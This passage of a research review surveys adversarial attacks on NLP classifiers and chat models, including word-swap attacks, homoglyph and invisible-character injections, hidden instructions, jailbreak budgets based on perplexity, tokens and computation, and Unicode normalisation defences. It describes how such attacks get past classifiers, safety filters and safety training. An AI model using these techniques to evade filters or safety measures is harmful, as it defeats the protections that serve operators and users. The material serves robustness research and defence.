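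Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. They raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98 and rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged. These were the results against BERT classifiers, with human ratings for three of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
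|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film review sentences | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it raised success again to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar checker made almost no difference. When both attacks worked under the same constraints, the genetic attack's search was slightly more successful than TextFooler's, at 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler had seemed more successful earlier because it had a larger budget.

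BERT may still be vulnerable to changes that keep the meaning. The strict attack can only swap single words, and its high thresholds leave it few candidates. Morris and colleagues leave open how robust BERT would be to careful paraphrases.

The strict attack found texts that evaded the grammar checker as well as the classifier. The checker found no new errors in the attack's output, but Chiang and Lee noticed wrong verb forms in many of the texts. To test the checker, they took 1,039 correct sentences and changed an average of 4.37 verbs in each to the wrong form. The checker flagged an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

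### Attacks on the similarity measure itself

Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, applied the same suspicion to measures of meaning. An attack on a classifier F with a similarity measure S looks for an altered text x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Morris calls such a text a first-order adversarial example if it keeps the meaning, which makes the classifier's answer an error. If the meaning has changed and S failed to detect it, the error is in S, and the text is a second-order adversarial example. In one case, a classifier correctly answered that a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side implied that "two men are sitting down". When the statement became "two women are standing down", the classifier correctly answered that it contradicted the sentence. But the similarity of the two statements was 0.93, so a typical attack would have counted the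 new answer as the classifier's error.

Morris also attacked similarity measures by replacing at least three words with their antonyms while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. Morris then rated each measure by varying the threshold and comparing how often this attack and an ordinary synonym attack succeeded. A measure's rating is near 1 if it lets through many synonym attacks before it lets through the antonyms, and 0 if it lets both through at the same threshold. Across nine classifiers, the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses had ratings between 0.38 and 0.73, while BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, had ratings between 0.29 and 0.59. Yet BERTScore had done better than the encoder on a standard set of deceptive paraphrases, so a good result on a fixed benchmark did not predict how well a measure would resist attack.

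At any given threshold, first-order examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones, and Morris infers that most published adversarial examples may be real classifier errors. But the first-order count includes every successful WordNet synonym swap that passed the filters, and no human checked them. Many WordNet swaps use the wrong sense of a word, so some of these examples are probably invalid too.

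### The circularity

The underlying problem can be set out as an argument:

1. An altered text counts as a successful attack only if it fools the classifier and keeps the meaning of the original.
2. Researchers cannot compute sameness of meaning directly, so they rely on a second model, or on synonym lists made with one.
3. The second model has the weakness under test. It too can respond to the surface of a text and get the meaning wrong.
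4. The attack searches for texts that the second model treats as equivalent and the classifier treats differently. Such a disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, but not which one.
5. So the attack success rate reflects the errors of both models, and cannot by itself measure the robustness of either.

An attack may search through thousands of candidates for one text, so even if the similarity model rarely accepts a text whose meaning has changed, the search is likely to find one. When some of the texts that fool the classifier have changed meaning, accuracy under attack is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy, which could be higher than the measured figure. If the similarity model instead rejects faithful paraphrases, the attack never tries them, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

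The claim that both models share a weakness is the easiest to dispute. A similarity model could be much better than the classifier, or fail on different inputs, and then most disagreements would be classifier errors. Researchers have to check this case by case against human judgement.

### Calibrating the threshold with people

The usual reply to the circularity is that people can set the threshold. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues produced 100 altered texts at each of five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each text. They chose 0.98 because judges agreed on average that the meaning had survived at that level. This breaks the circularity because the final authority is human judgment rather than a model.

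But setting this one threshold took 5,000 ratings, and the threshold applies to only one encoder. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) used other measures and set thresholds of 0.61 and 0.77 after three people rated 200 pairs of texts. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether 0.61 on one scale is stricter than 0.98 on another.

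A threshold set by averages also rejects some texts that keep the meaning and accepts some that change it. Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 exclude many swaps that their own crowdworkers had accepted. People don't fully agree on what counts as the same meaning either. The three raters in the 2026 study agreed perfectly on whether a text was coherent, but their agreement on whether two texts were equivalent was only 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings cover texts from only one attack, so the threshold may not hold for a new attack designed to exploit the similarity measure.

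### Language models as judges of meaning

Recent studies often ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Such a model can take context into account, and in one test it agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged 150 examples. The agreement scores were 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people.

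That is encouraging, but a random sample won't reveal how the judge behaves on texts that an attacker has selected to fool it. Individual verdicts can also look doubtful. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which studies safety filters, treats "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that". One filter's score fell from 0.96 to 0.72 between the two, which the paper counts as instability. Arguably, though, only "I cannot assist with that" is clearly a refusal. Model judges also have biases. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) found that emojis and formatting can raise the scores that judges of text quality give, even when the meaning stays the same.

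Some researchers add a second check to the judge's verdict. *perturber* (2026), a system for rewording text, also reports edit distance, because the judge's approval proves little if the text has barely changed. Embedding similarity would have been less useful because it partly tracked the judge's verdicts. Edit distance shows that the text has changed, but the judge could still be wrong about the meaning.

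### Meaning-preserving rewrites and aligned models

For aligned chat models, which developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, the corresponding question is whether a model that refuses a request in one wording also refuses it in others.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four others. No type of rewording was the most dangerous for every model, and several made unsafe responses less common. But different requests got unsafe responses in different wordings. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Chance doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no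 safe response became unsafe. Rewording harmless requests also led to new refusals for 6% to 18% of them.

A model judge found that the harmful intent survived in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the type of rewording. The same judge also decided which responses were unsafe, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this may be circular. Leaving out the rewordings that the judge rejected hardly changed the results. For the most sensitive model, the share of requests with at least one unsafe response fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. However, this check can't account for changes of intent that the judge missed.

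The effect looks larger when researchers pick the worst wording for each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, with 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst paraphrase. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because each extra paraphrase is another opportunity to sample a harmful response. Other behaviour can be stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in models' choices in decision problems across 262 paraphrases that two judges had approved.

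Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, found a much larger effect without relying on a similarity score. They rewrote prompts using simple fixed rules that can be reversed exactly, so no information was lost, although the result looked nothing like ordinary English. The models first had to learn the new form through further training or from examples in the prompt. The researchers use reversibility only as a working definition of preserved meaning, and note that reversibility alone does not guarantee that meaning is preserved.

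After such training, GPT-4.1 mini scored 62.7% on a test of general knowledge in plain English and 53.0% in the new form, and it scored slightly higher in the new form on science questions and school mathematics. Its rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests rose from 13.3% to 74.3%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given only examples in the prompt, lost at most 7.3 points on the same three tests. Its rate of unsafe responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from zero to 12%.

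This design avoids much of the circularity because the ability tests have known answers. A model that solves mathematics problems in the new form has evidently recovered their meaning, so a change in meaning probably doesn't explain its unsafe responses. The main training experiments included harmful examples in the new form, which could also have made the models less safe. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B without any, its unsafe responses still rose from 1.7% in plain English to 40.3% in the new form. These figures come from 100 harmful requests per run and an artificial way of writing that the models had only just learned, so they may not carry over to ordinary paraphrases.

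## Budgets based on what a human reader notices

The rewritten prompts of Li and colleagues are obviously not ordinary English. Many researchers rule out such texts by requiring that people not notice the attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary for any adversarial attack, and adds that researchers enforce it with automatic measures because asking people is inefficient and expensive. This requirement is usually called imperceptibility, a term that covers at least three different limits.

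- *Identical appearance.* The altered text looks the same on screen as the original, for example because a Cyrillic letter has replaced the Latin letter it resembles.
- *Unnoticed change.* The change is visible, but the reader misses it, as people often miss a "the" that appears twice in a row.
- *No suspicion.* The reader sees something odd and thinks of a harmless explanation. Most people who read that Soweto was "in a mooP of optimism" would blame a typing error.

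Software can check whether the original and altered texts look identical by comparing images of them. Measuring whether readers notice a change or grow suspicious takes experiments with people, because noticing depends on how carefully they read and suspicion depends on what they expect.

### Characters that look alike or don't show

Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. Some code points look the same on screen, and others are invisible. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied how language models handle such code points. They call a change imperceptible if it leaves the displayed text the same or is too subtle for the average reader to notice in common fonts. Four kinds of character can produce such changes: look-alikes (homoglyphs), invisible characters, control characters that alter the display order,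 and control characters that delete neighbouring characters.

The title of their paper contains 1,000 invisible characters. The paper's introduction includes a string that looks like "123" but has 100 characters, so its edit distance from the ordinary "123" is 97. A budget of three edits would forbid this string, even though no reader could tell it from the original, but would allow "unwatchable" to become "watchable", which takes two edits.

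Identical appearance also defines a perturbation set. If r(x) is the image of the text x on screen, then

B(x) = { x′ : r(x′) = r(x) }.

A text that looks unchanged to a reader can be any edit distance from the original, because an attacker can always add another invisible character. Even a small number of edits can produce an enormous set of such texts. With three kinds of invisible character, there are C(105, 5) × 3⁵, or about 23 billion, ways to add exactly five of them to a text of 100 characters. If 40 of the text's letters have one look-alike each, swapping any selection of them gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, versions.

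Boucher and colleagues measured their budget in injections. An invisible character, a look-alike, and a ten-character sequence that reverses part of the display order each count as one injection, so a budget of five can mean 5 characters or 50. In their tests on translation, toxicity detection and other tasks, one injection significantly worsened the vulnerable models' performance, and three made most of them useless. In one example, the screen showed a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation named account 4321.

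Look-alike characters were a security problem long before attackers used them against language models. In July 2000, scammers fooled people with a web address that spelled "paypal" with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", because the two letters look the same. Language models receive text as codes instead of shapes, so a familiar word with one look-alike letter from another alphabet may reach the model as a rare or unknown token, even if a human reader doesn't notice the change.

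Newer models cope better, but not reliably. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop students from pasting online exam questions into chatbots, so they inserted invisible characters after every visible one. Inserting one after each visible character puts a 200-character question 200 edits from the original. On school mathematics problems, this lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-30B's from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, accuracy was 70.6% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 2.2% for Qwen3-30B. Inserting visible characters such as asterisks generally hurt Qwen3-30B's accuracy more than inserting invisible ones, so how noticeable an edit is to people does not reliably predict how much it disrupts a model.

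Small classifiers are still easy to mislead. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector's catch rate for machine-written texts fell from 100% to 59% when each text contained about 60 look-alike characters.

Whether two texts look identical also depends on the reader's software. A font that lacks a rare character usually shows an empty box in its place. Boucher and colleagues used one widely available font to decide which characters counted as invisible. Most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker who relies on someone else copying and pasting the text can't use deletion characters.

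### How normalisation shrinks the set

Normalisation converts different encodings of the same text into one standard form. Let N be the conversion, and suppose that the model only ever receives N(x′). The texts that can actually reach it are then

{ N(x′) : x′ ∈ B(x) }.

If N turns every text that looks like x into the same string, no attack within B(x) can change the answer. This simple certificate holds for any number of invisible edits. It is hard to find an N that merges all the texts that look alike without also merging texts that look different.

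The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes NFC, which merges only different encodings of the same character, and NFKC, which also removes many formatting differences. Neither of these standard forms turns a Cyrillic letter into its Latin look-alike, because Unicode treats the two as different characters.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) defines a "skeleton" for detecting look-alike strings. To compute it, a program splits accented letters into letter and accent, removes normally invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard character for its shape, and splits accents again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. This test catches "paypal" with one Cyrillic "a", and also "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic, which a check for mixed alphabets would miss.

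| Method | What it merges | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | "Ç" as one character, and "C" plus a separate cedilla | Leaves look-alikes and invisible characters in place |
| NFKC | The same, plus pairs such as "¼" and "1/4" | Also turns 2⁵ into 25 |
| Skeleton | Look-alikes from different alphabets, and texts that differ only in invisible characters | Also merges the digit "1" with the letter "l" |

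The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It can change the meaning of a mathematics question, for example. Skeletons are for comparing names, such as web addresses, and not for display. A model given skeletons instead of the original text would receive letters in place of numbers. If X is confusable with Y, and Y with Z, then X also counts as confusable with Z, so the test can match strings that don't look alike, just as chains of near-synonyms connected "good" to "terrible". The Unicode Consortium accepts this because measuring how similar two characters look would take far more computation.

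A filter that deletes every invisible character damages legitimate text in languages where some of these characters change how words look, though it seems harmless in English. The zero-width non-joiner, which pads out "123" in the paper by Boucher and colleagues, keeps neighbouring letters from connecting. One Persian word means "a letter" with it and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without it, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a related character to look right. Look-alike checks have a similar problem with Russian, since many ordinary Cyrillic strings could also pass for Latin ones.

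How much these losses matter depends on the task. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, uses a hand-picked table to replace look-alike characters, then strips accents and every character that Unicode classes as formatting. Losing that information would be unacceptable in a translation system, but a detector only has to return a label. Normalising the text to be classified was an effective defence, but normalising the training data removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

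Boucher and colleagues tested a defense that turns the text into an image and has software read it back. This blocked every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most that used look-alikes. But the software made mistakes of its own, and the translation model's score on unaltered text fell by 6.2%.

Other proposals change less of the text. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with its normalised version and raising an alert when control or formatting characters have disappeared. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of hidden instructions, recommends filtering the particular patterns that can carry a message rather than whole categories of characters. Both approaches leave Persian and Sinhala text mostly unchanged, but they don't reduce the set to a single member, so the simple guarantee no longer holds.

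### What readers noticed in altered reviews

Swapped words stay visible after any normalisation, so whether they count as imperceptible depends on whether readers notice them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* is the largest test of this for word swaps. Its 378 participants first saw ten short reviews in random order, five original and five altered by attacks that replace words. Nobody saw two versions of the same review. For each review, participants identified the sentiment, judged the grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they said a computer had altered it, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They then looked for the changed words in four more altered reviews, knowing how many there were.

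Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the originals. Across the nine attacks, the rate ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%, so even the least conspicuous attack was suspected about twice as often as the original reviews. Participants were more suspicious of reviews with more replaced words.

Participants had more trouble finding the changed words. In the reviews they suspected, they marked 45.28% of the replaced words, or 52.38% when they knew how many there were. So they missed about half the replacements, even though most of the altered reviews seemed wrong to them. An attack can therefore make a text suspicious to readers even if they don't notice many of the word changes.

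Clarity seems to explain much of the suspicion:

| Clarity of the altered review | Share suspected |
|---|---|
| 1 (not clear) | 86.8% |
| 2 (barely clear) | 75.7% |
| 3 (almost clear) | 56.7% |
| 4 (very clear) | 25.5% |

Participants were hardly more suspicious of altered reviews that remained very clear than of the originals. The role of grammar is less certain. The study reports that grammatical mistakes did not make people more suspicious, but its table leaves some doubt about which suspicion rate belongs to the reviews they judged grammatical and which to those they judged ungrammatical.

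The study concludes that these attacks are impractical where people check the text, because fake news or a phishing email has to get past the reader as well as the filter. That conclusion follows for readers who are looking for tampering, as the participants were. They knew that some reviews had been altered, and in the first part half of them had been. Someone reading reviews to choose a restaurant has no such warning and would presumably suspect fewer of them.

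False alarms also limit human checks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered, and a moderator removes every review that looks suspicious. At the rates in the study, the moderator would catch 60 of the altered reviews but also remove about 2,120 of the 9,900 genuine ones, which is too many for a website to accept. A moderator who removed only the strangest reviews would remove fewer genuine ones but miss more altered ones.

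The results cover only word swaps in English reviews of at most 50 words. The researchers left out character edits because people notice them easily and spell checkers can often reverse them. But a reader who notices a misspelling may not suspect an attack, since honest writers often misspell words.

Other research on misspellings confuses noticing a change with having trouble understanding the text. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) describes a disagreement over which character changes people perceive. It cites studies from 1976 and 2002 as evidence that scrambled letters inside words don't affect readers, and one from 2006 in which such changes sometimes stopped people from understanding the text. Both findings are about comprehension, and a reader can understand a scrambled word while still noticing that it is scrambled.

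### The argument that attackers don't need to hide

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this effort is misdirected. Someone who posts abuse on a website with an automatic filter wants to get past the filter and convey the abuse, and neither goal requires the changes to be small or hard to see. A limit on visibility therefore restricts the researcher's simulated attacker but not the real one. Chen and colleagues put fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of the number of edits and the quality of the writing.

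They compared published attacks with a simple method of their own, which makes crude, visible changes of the kind that ordinary users make. The attacker could see only whether the filter, a BERT classifier, accepted or rejected each text. These are the results for offensive tweets, with people's ratings of how well toxic posts kept their harmful meaning:

| Attack | Success | Queries per text | Meaning kept (maximum 2) |
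|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| Crude visible changes | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The attacks that choose plausible substitute words often destroyed the insult, so requiring plausible words to keep the attack hidden made it less useful to the attacker. The crude method's advantage was smaller on other tasks. For fake reviews, its texts scored 1.78 for meaning, compared with 1.71 for TextFooler's. On two collections of emails, no attack got more than 7% of its texts past the spam filter.

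Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read well, and want researchers to give up naturalness only where it conflicts with the more important goals. This leaves a narrower disagreement with the study of human readers, which lists hate speech beside phishing among the texts that must seem natural. Phishing works only if the reader believes it, but odd spelling doesn't stop a reader from understanding an insult, which is enough for it to work.

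The case against assuming that attackers hide their changes is stronger for chat models. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which presents a certified safety filter, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that a user trying to get round a model's safety training has no reason to disguise the changes. Some successful jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by obvious gibberish, which can be longer than the request. Defences that assume attackers only substitute synonyms or make minor changes don't cover such prompts.

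By this argument, a limit on how visible an attack can be describes a real attacker only if a person reads the text, would object to what they notice, and can still act on it. Three cases show how much this depends on what the person would object to.

Suppose a forum runs a classifier on every post, and a moderator reads the posts that users report. Someone posting an insult needs it to stay legible, which still allows plenty of visible changes. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tested 108 typographic alterations of toxic text and found 21 that consistently left readers able to recognise the toxicity. Hiding the edits gains this attacker little, because the moderator would object to the insult however it was spelled. Avoiding suspicion does matter for a fake recommendation, because readers may well object to signs that a computer wrote it. The same forum therefore needs different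 limits for different attackers.

When a model screens job applications and a recruiter reads those that pass, the applicant has to satisfy both. The recruiter would object to tampering but has never seen an unaltered version, so they can only judge whether the application looks odd. Even changes that look like honest mistakes may hurt the applicant, because a recruiter can reject someone for careless spelling without suspecting an attack. The budget that fits best allows only changes that leave the application looking identical, such as invisible characters, which could reach the model without the recruiter seeing them.

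How well this would work depends on the system. *Reverse CAPTCHA* tested five models from two companies. Without tools, the models followed invisible instructions at most 17% of the time. Access to tools, such as the ability to run code, raised the rate. An employer could also remove the hidden text before screening, or show the recruiter exactly what the model received.

A user writing their own prompt to a chatbot has no human reader to hide the changes from, so none of the three limits applies. The company's staff might read the conversation later, but they would object to the harmful request whether or not it was surrounded by strange characters.

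When a user pastes in text that someone else wrote, it matters whether the user notices the perturbation. For example, the invisible characters that Zhuo and colleagues put in exam questions have to go unnoticed, because a student who knew about them could delete them before asking the chatbot for the answer.

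## Budgets on fluency, length, queries and computation

None of the budgets discussed so far limits a jailbreaker who writes a prompt from scratch, but researchers still need some limit to compare attacks fairly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing chat models, notes that distance budgets provide such a limit for images but have no natural counterpart for chat models.

Without a common limit on attackers, researchers judged each new attack by its own measures of quality. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) list fluency, number of queries, running time and prompt length among these measures in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Under different measures, an attack that often succeeds with gibberish and one that succeeds less often with readable English could both rank first.

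Four limits have largely taken the place of distance:

- *Perplexity ceiling.* The attacker may submit any prompt whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, stays below a fixed value.
- *Added tokens.* The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and may add at most k tokens.
- *Queries.* The attacker may send the model at most a fixed number of prompts.
- *Computation.* The attacker may use at most a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

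Perplexity ceilings and added-token budgets still define a set of permitted texts, whereas query and computation budgets permit any prompt the attacker can find within the allowed queries or computation.

### Added tokens

If x is the harmful request and s is the added text, the perturbation set is

B(x) = { x + s : s has at most k tokens }.

This budget allows only insertions, all in one place. The request stays intact, so researchers don't need a similarity score to verify that. An addition such as "Ignore that and tell me a joke" would still change what the whole prompt asks for, but it wouldn't produce a harmful answer.

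The budget limits only length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^102 possible additions of 20 tokens, and most are gibberish. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) included a token budget in an early list of what a threat model for chat models should specify. They warned that small differences between studies, such as how many tokens the attacker may change, can cause large differences in results. A defence fitted to narrow limits is also more likely to fail once someone loosens them.

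Tests have to exclude token sequences that can't be produced by typing. Older software checked only the added part of the prompt, so it missed tokens that merge where the addition meets the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* reports that this problem affected 94% of 3,000 runs of one gradient-based attack.

### The bigram perplexity threat model

Boreiko and colleagues built a threat model around a perplexity ceiling that anyone can compute by counting. It uses bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. The estimated probability that token b follows token a is

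P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + V),

where C(a, b) is how often b follows a in a large collection of text, C(a) is how often a occurs, and V is the number of different tokens. Adding 1 to each pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is

PPL = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7),

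the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities.

As a toy example, suppose the whole collection is three windows of three words each, "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", so V is 5. "The" occurs three times, twice before "cat", so P(cat | the) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 5) = 3/8. "Cat" occurs twice, once before "sat", so P(sat | cat) = (1 + 1) / (2 + 5) = 2/7. The perplexity of "the cat sat" is therefore the square root of 8/3 × 7/2, or about 3.1.

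| Text | Inverse probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | 8/3 and 7/2 | 3.1 |
| the dog ran | 4 and 6 | 4.9 |
| cat the sat | 7 and 8 | 7.5 |

A ceiling of 5 accepts "the dog ran", although that sentence isn't in the collection. It also accepts "the cat sat" but rejects "cat the sat", which contains the same words. The ceiling doesn't restrict meaning, so an attacker could replace "the cat sat" with "the dog ran".

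For the real model, Boreiko and colleagues counted token pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, program code and other text from Dolma, a public collection. A prompt passes if every run of eight consecutive tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. They chose this threshold because 99.9% of such runs in ordinary text fall below it. In a separate set of 27,630 instructions, about the same share of prompts passed.

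That ceiling is very loose. The tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. Ordinary text can score higher than that because it contains rare pairs. If a token occurs a billion times and some other token never follows it, the inverse probability of that pair is about a billion. A window with one such pair and six pairs with inverse probabilities of 1,000 has a perplexity of about 7,200 and passes. Replacing one of those six with a second billion-level pair raises the perplexity to about 51,800, and the window fails.

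The short window prevents an attacker from diluting gibberish with ordinary text. For example, a prompt might contain 180 pairs whose inverse probability is 1,000 and 20 pairs whose inverse probability is ten million. Its perplexity is about 2,500 over the whole prompt, but ten million in a window that lies entirely within the gibberish.

Many filters compute perplexity with a large language model instead. Boreiko and colleagues preferred counts because looking them up takes little computation and gives the same score whichever model is under attack. A researcher can also see which pair made a prompt fail the filter. Because a table of counts is not a neural network, it avoids part of the circularity that affects similarity scores. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because ordinary text contains many that never occur in the collection.

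The threat model also records computation, using the standard estimate

FLOPs ≈ 2 × tokens × parameters

for running a model once. Processing 500 tokens with a model of 7 billion parameters takes about 7 × 10^12 operations, or 7 teraFLOPs (TFLOPs). Computing a gradient costs about twice as much again. Instead of choosing one cap, the researchers plotted success against computation, so readers can choose their own. The attacker may know everything about the model but gets only a single message, and can't change the developer's safety instructions that precede it.

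### What the ceiling did to attacks

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They used 300 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. These are average success rates, first without the ceiling and then after the researchers had adapted each attack to it:

| Kind of attack | No ceiling | Adapted to the ceiling |
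|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gradient-based | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Fluent by design (three attacks) | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

The filter cut the success of random search and the gradient-based attack to practically zero when neither was adapted to it. Testing only unadapted attacks would therefore have made the defence look almost perfect. After adaptation, the filter reduced random search's success rate by only 7 percentage points on average, with reductions ranging from zero on one model to 19 points on Llama 2 7B (from 0.82 to 0.63).

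So a ceiling that admits nearly all ordinary text stops attackers who ignore it, but hardly limits those who plan for it. The low success of the three fluent attacks is probably due to weaker search rather than the demand for fluency, since random search succeeded far more often under the same ceiling. These models are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. The ceiling also has no effect on attacks that work with ordinary text, which are discussed later.

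One objection is that the filter measures fluency too crudely. It looks only at neighbouring tokens, so a string of common pairs can pass without forming a sentence. Boreiko and colleagues therefore ran random search against filters based on Llama 2 7B's own perplexity, using 50 requests:

| Filter | Success | Median computation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Bigram perplexity | 0.62 | 5.2 × 10^16 |
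| The model's own perplexity | 0.62 | 2.3 × 10^17 |

The more sophisticated measure didn't lower the attack's success any further, at least on this model, but it made the attack require about four and a half times the resources.

A stricter ceiling reduces attack success. With the ceiling set to pass only 95% of ordinary text, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But a service using that ceiling would reject one ordinary text in twenty, which would annoy its users.

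Even with the loose ceiling, the filter rejects far more than 0.1% of text in some languages. It rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but after translation it rejected 29% in German, 38% in French, 69% in Finnish and none in Korean or Chinese. The 99.9% pass rate for ordinary text therefore holds only for text like the mostly English collection used for the counts.

### What query and computation budgets measure

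Researchers disagree about whether a defense protects a model if attacks still succeed but need more computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the filter based on the model's own perplexity creates a false sense of security, because a test with a fixed amount of computation may end before the attack succeeds. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Risk Under Pressure*. In computer security, a system's work factor is the computational effort needed to break it, and a system can be secure in practice if that effort costs more than the attacker would gain. By that standard, a defense could protect a model by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if they could still succeed.

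A count of queries is a poor measure of this effort. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, each step of a gradient-based attack evaluated 128 candidate prompts, while each step of a template-based attack tried one. A limit of ten steps treats the two alike. The researchers therefore measured the average computation used per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of 200 requests. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model:

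| Kind of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Success on the larger model within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based | 8.2 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 15.5 TFLOPs | 38.9 TFLOPs | 97% |
| Gradient-based | 20.0 TFLOPs | 399.7 TFLOPs | 73% |

The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation against the larger model, but the template-based attack needed less than three times as much. An attacker would choose whichever working attack needs the least computation, so that amount is the model's work factor, and a researcher who tests only attacks that need more will overestimate it. The work factor also depends on the request. For one model with extra safety training, it differed about fivefold between harassment and cybercrime requests.

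None of these amounts would deter a serious attacker. The gradient-based runs took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to particular defences, which might need even less computation. FLOP counts also don't measure practical constraints such as memory and waiting time.

The FLOP count also omits human effort. Boreiko and colleagues count a jailbreak copied from a website as zero FLOPs, and their own strongest attack starts from a template that someone had to develop by hand. They reply that developers soon patch widely shared prompts, which limits the value of those prompts.

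Attacks can also use computation at different stages, and *AdversariaLLM* recommends counting the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample answers to it. An attack that searches for one good prompt uses nearly all its computation on the search, much of which can run on the attacker's own computer. An attack that tries random changes uses its computation on queries to the target, which the provider can see.

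### How success grows with attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual jailbreak requests follow this pattern. The average success rate over many requests rises much more slowly because p varies between requests.

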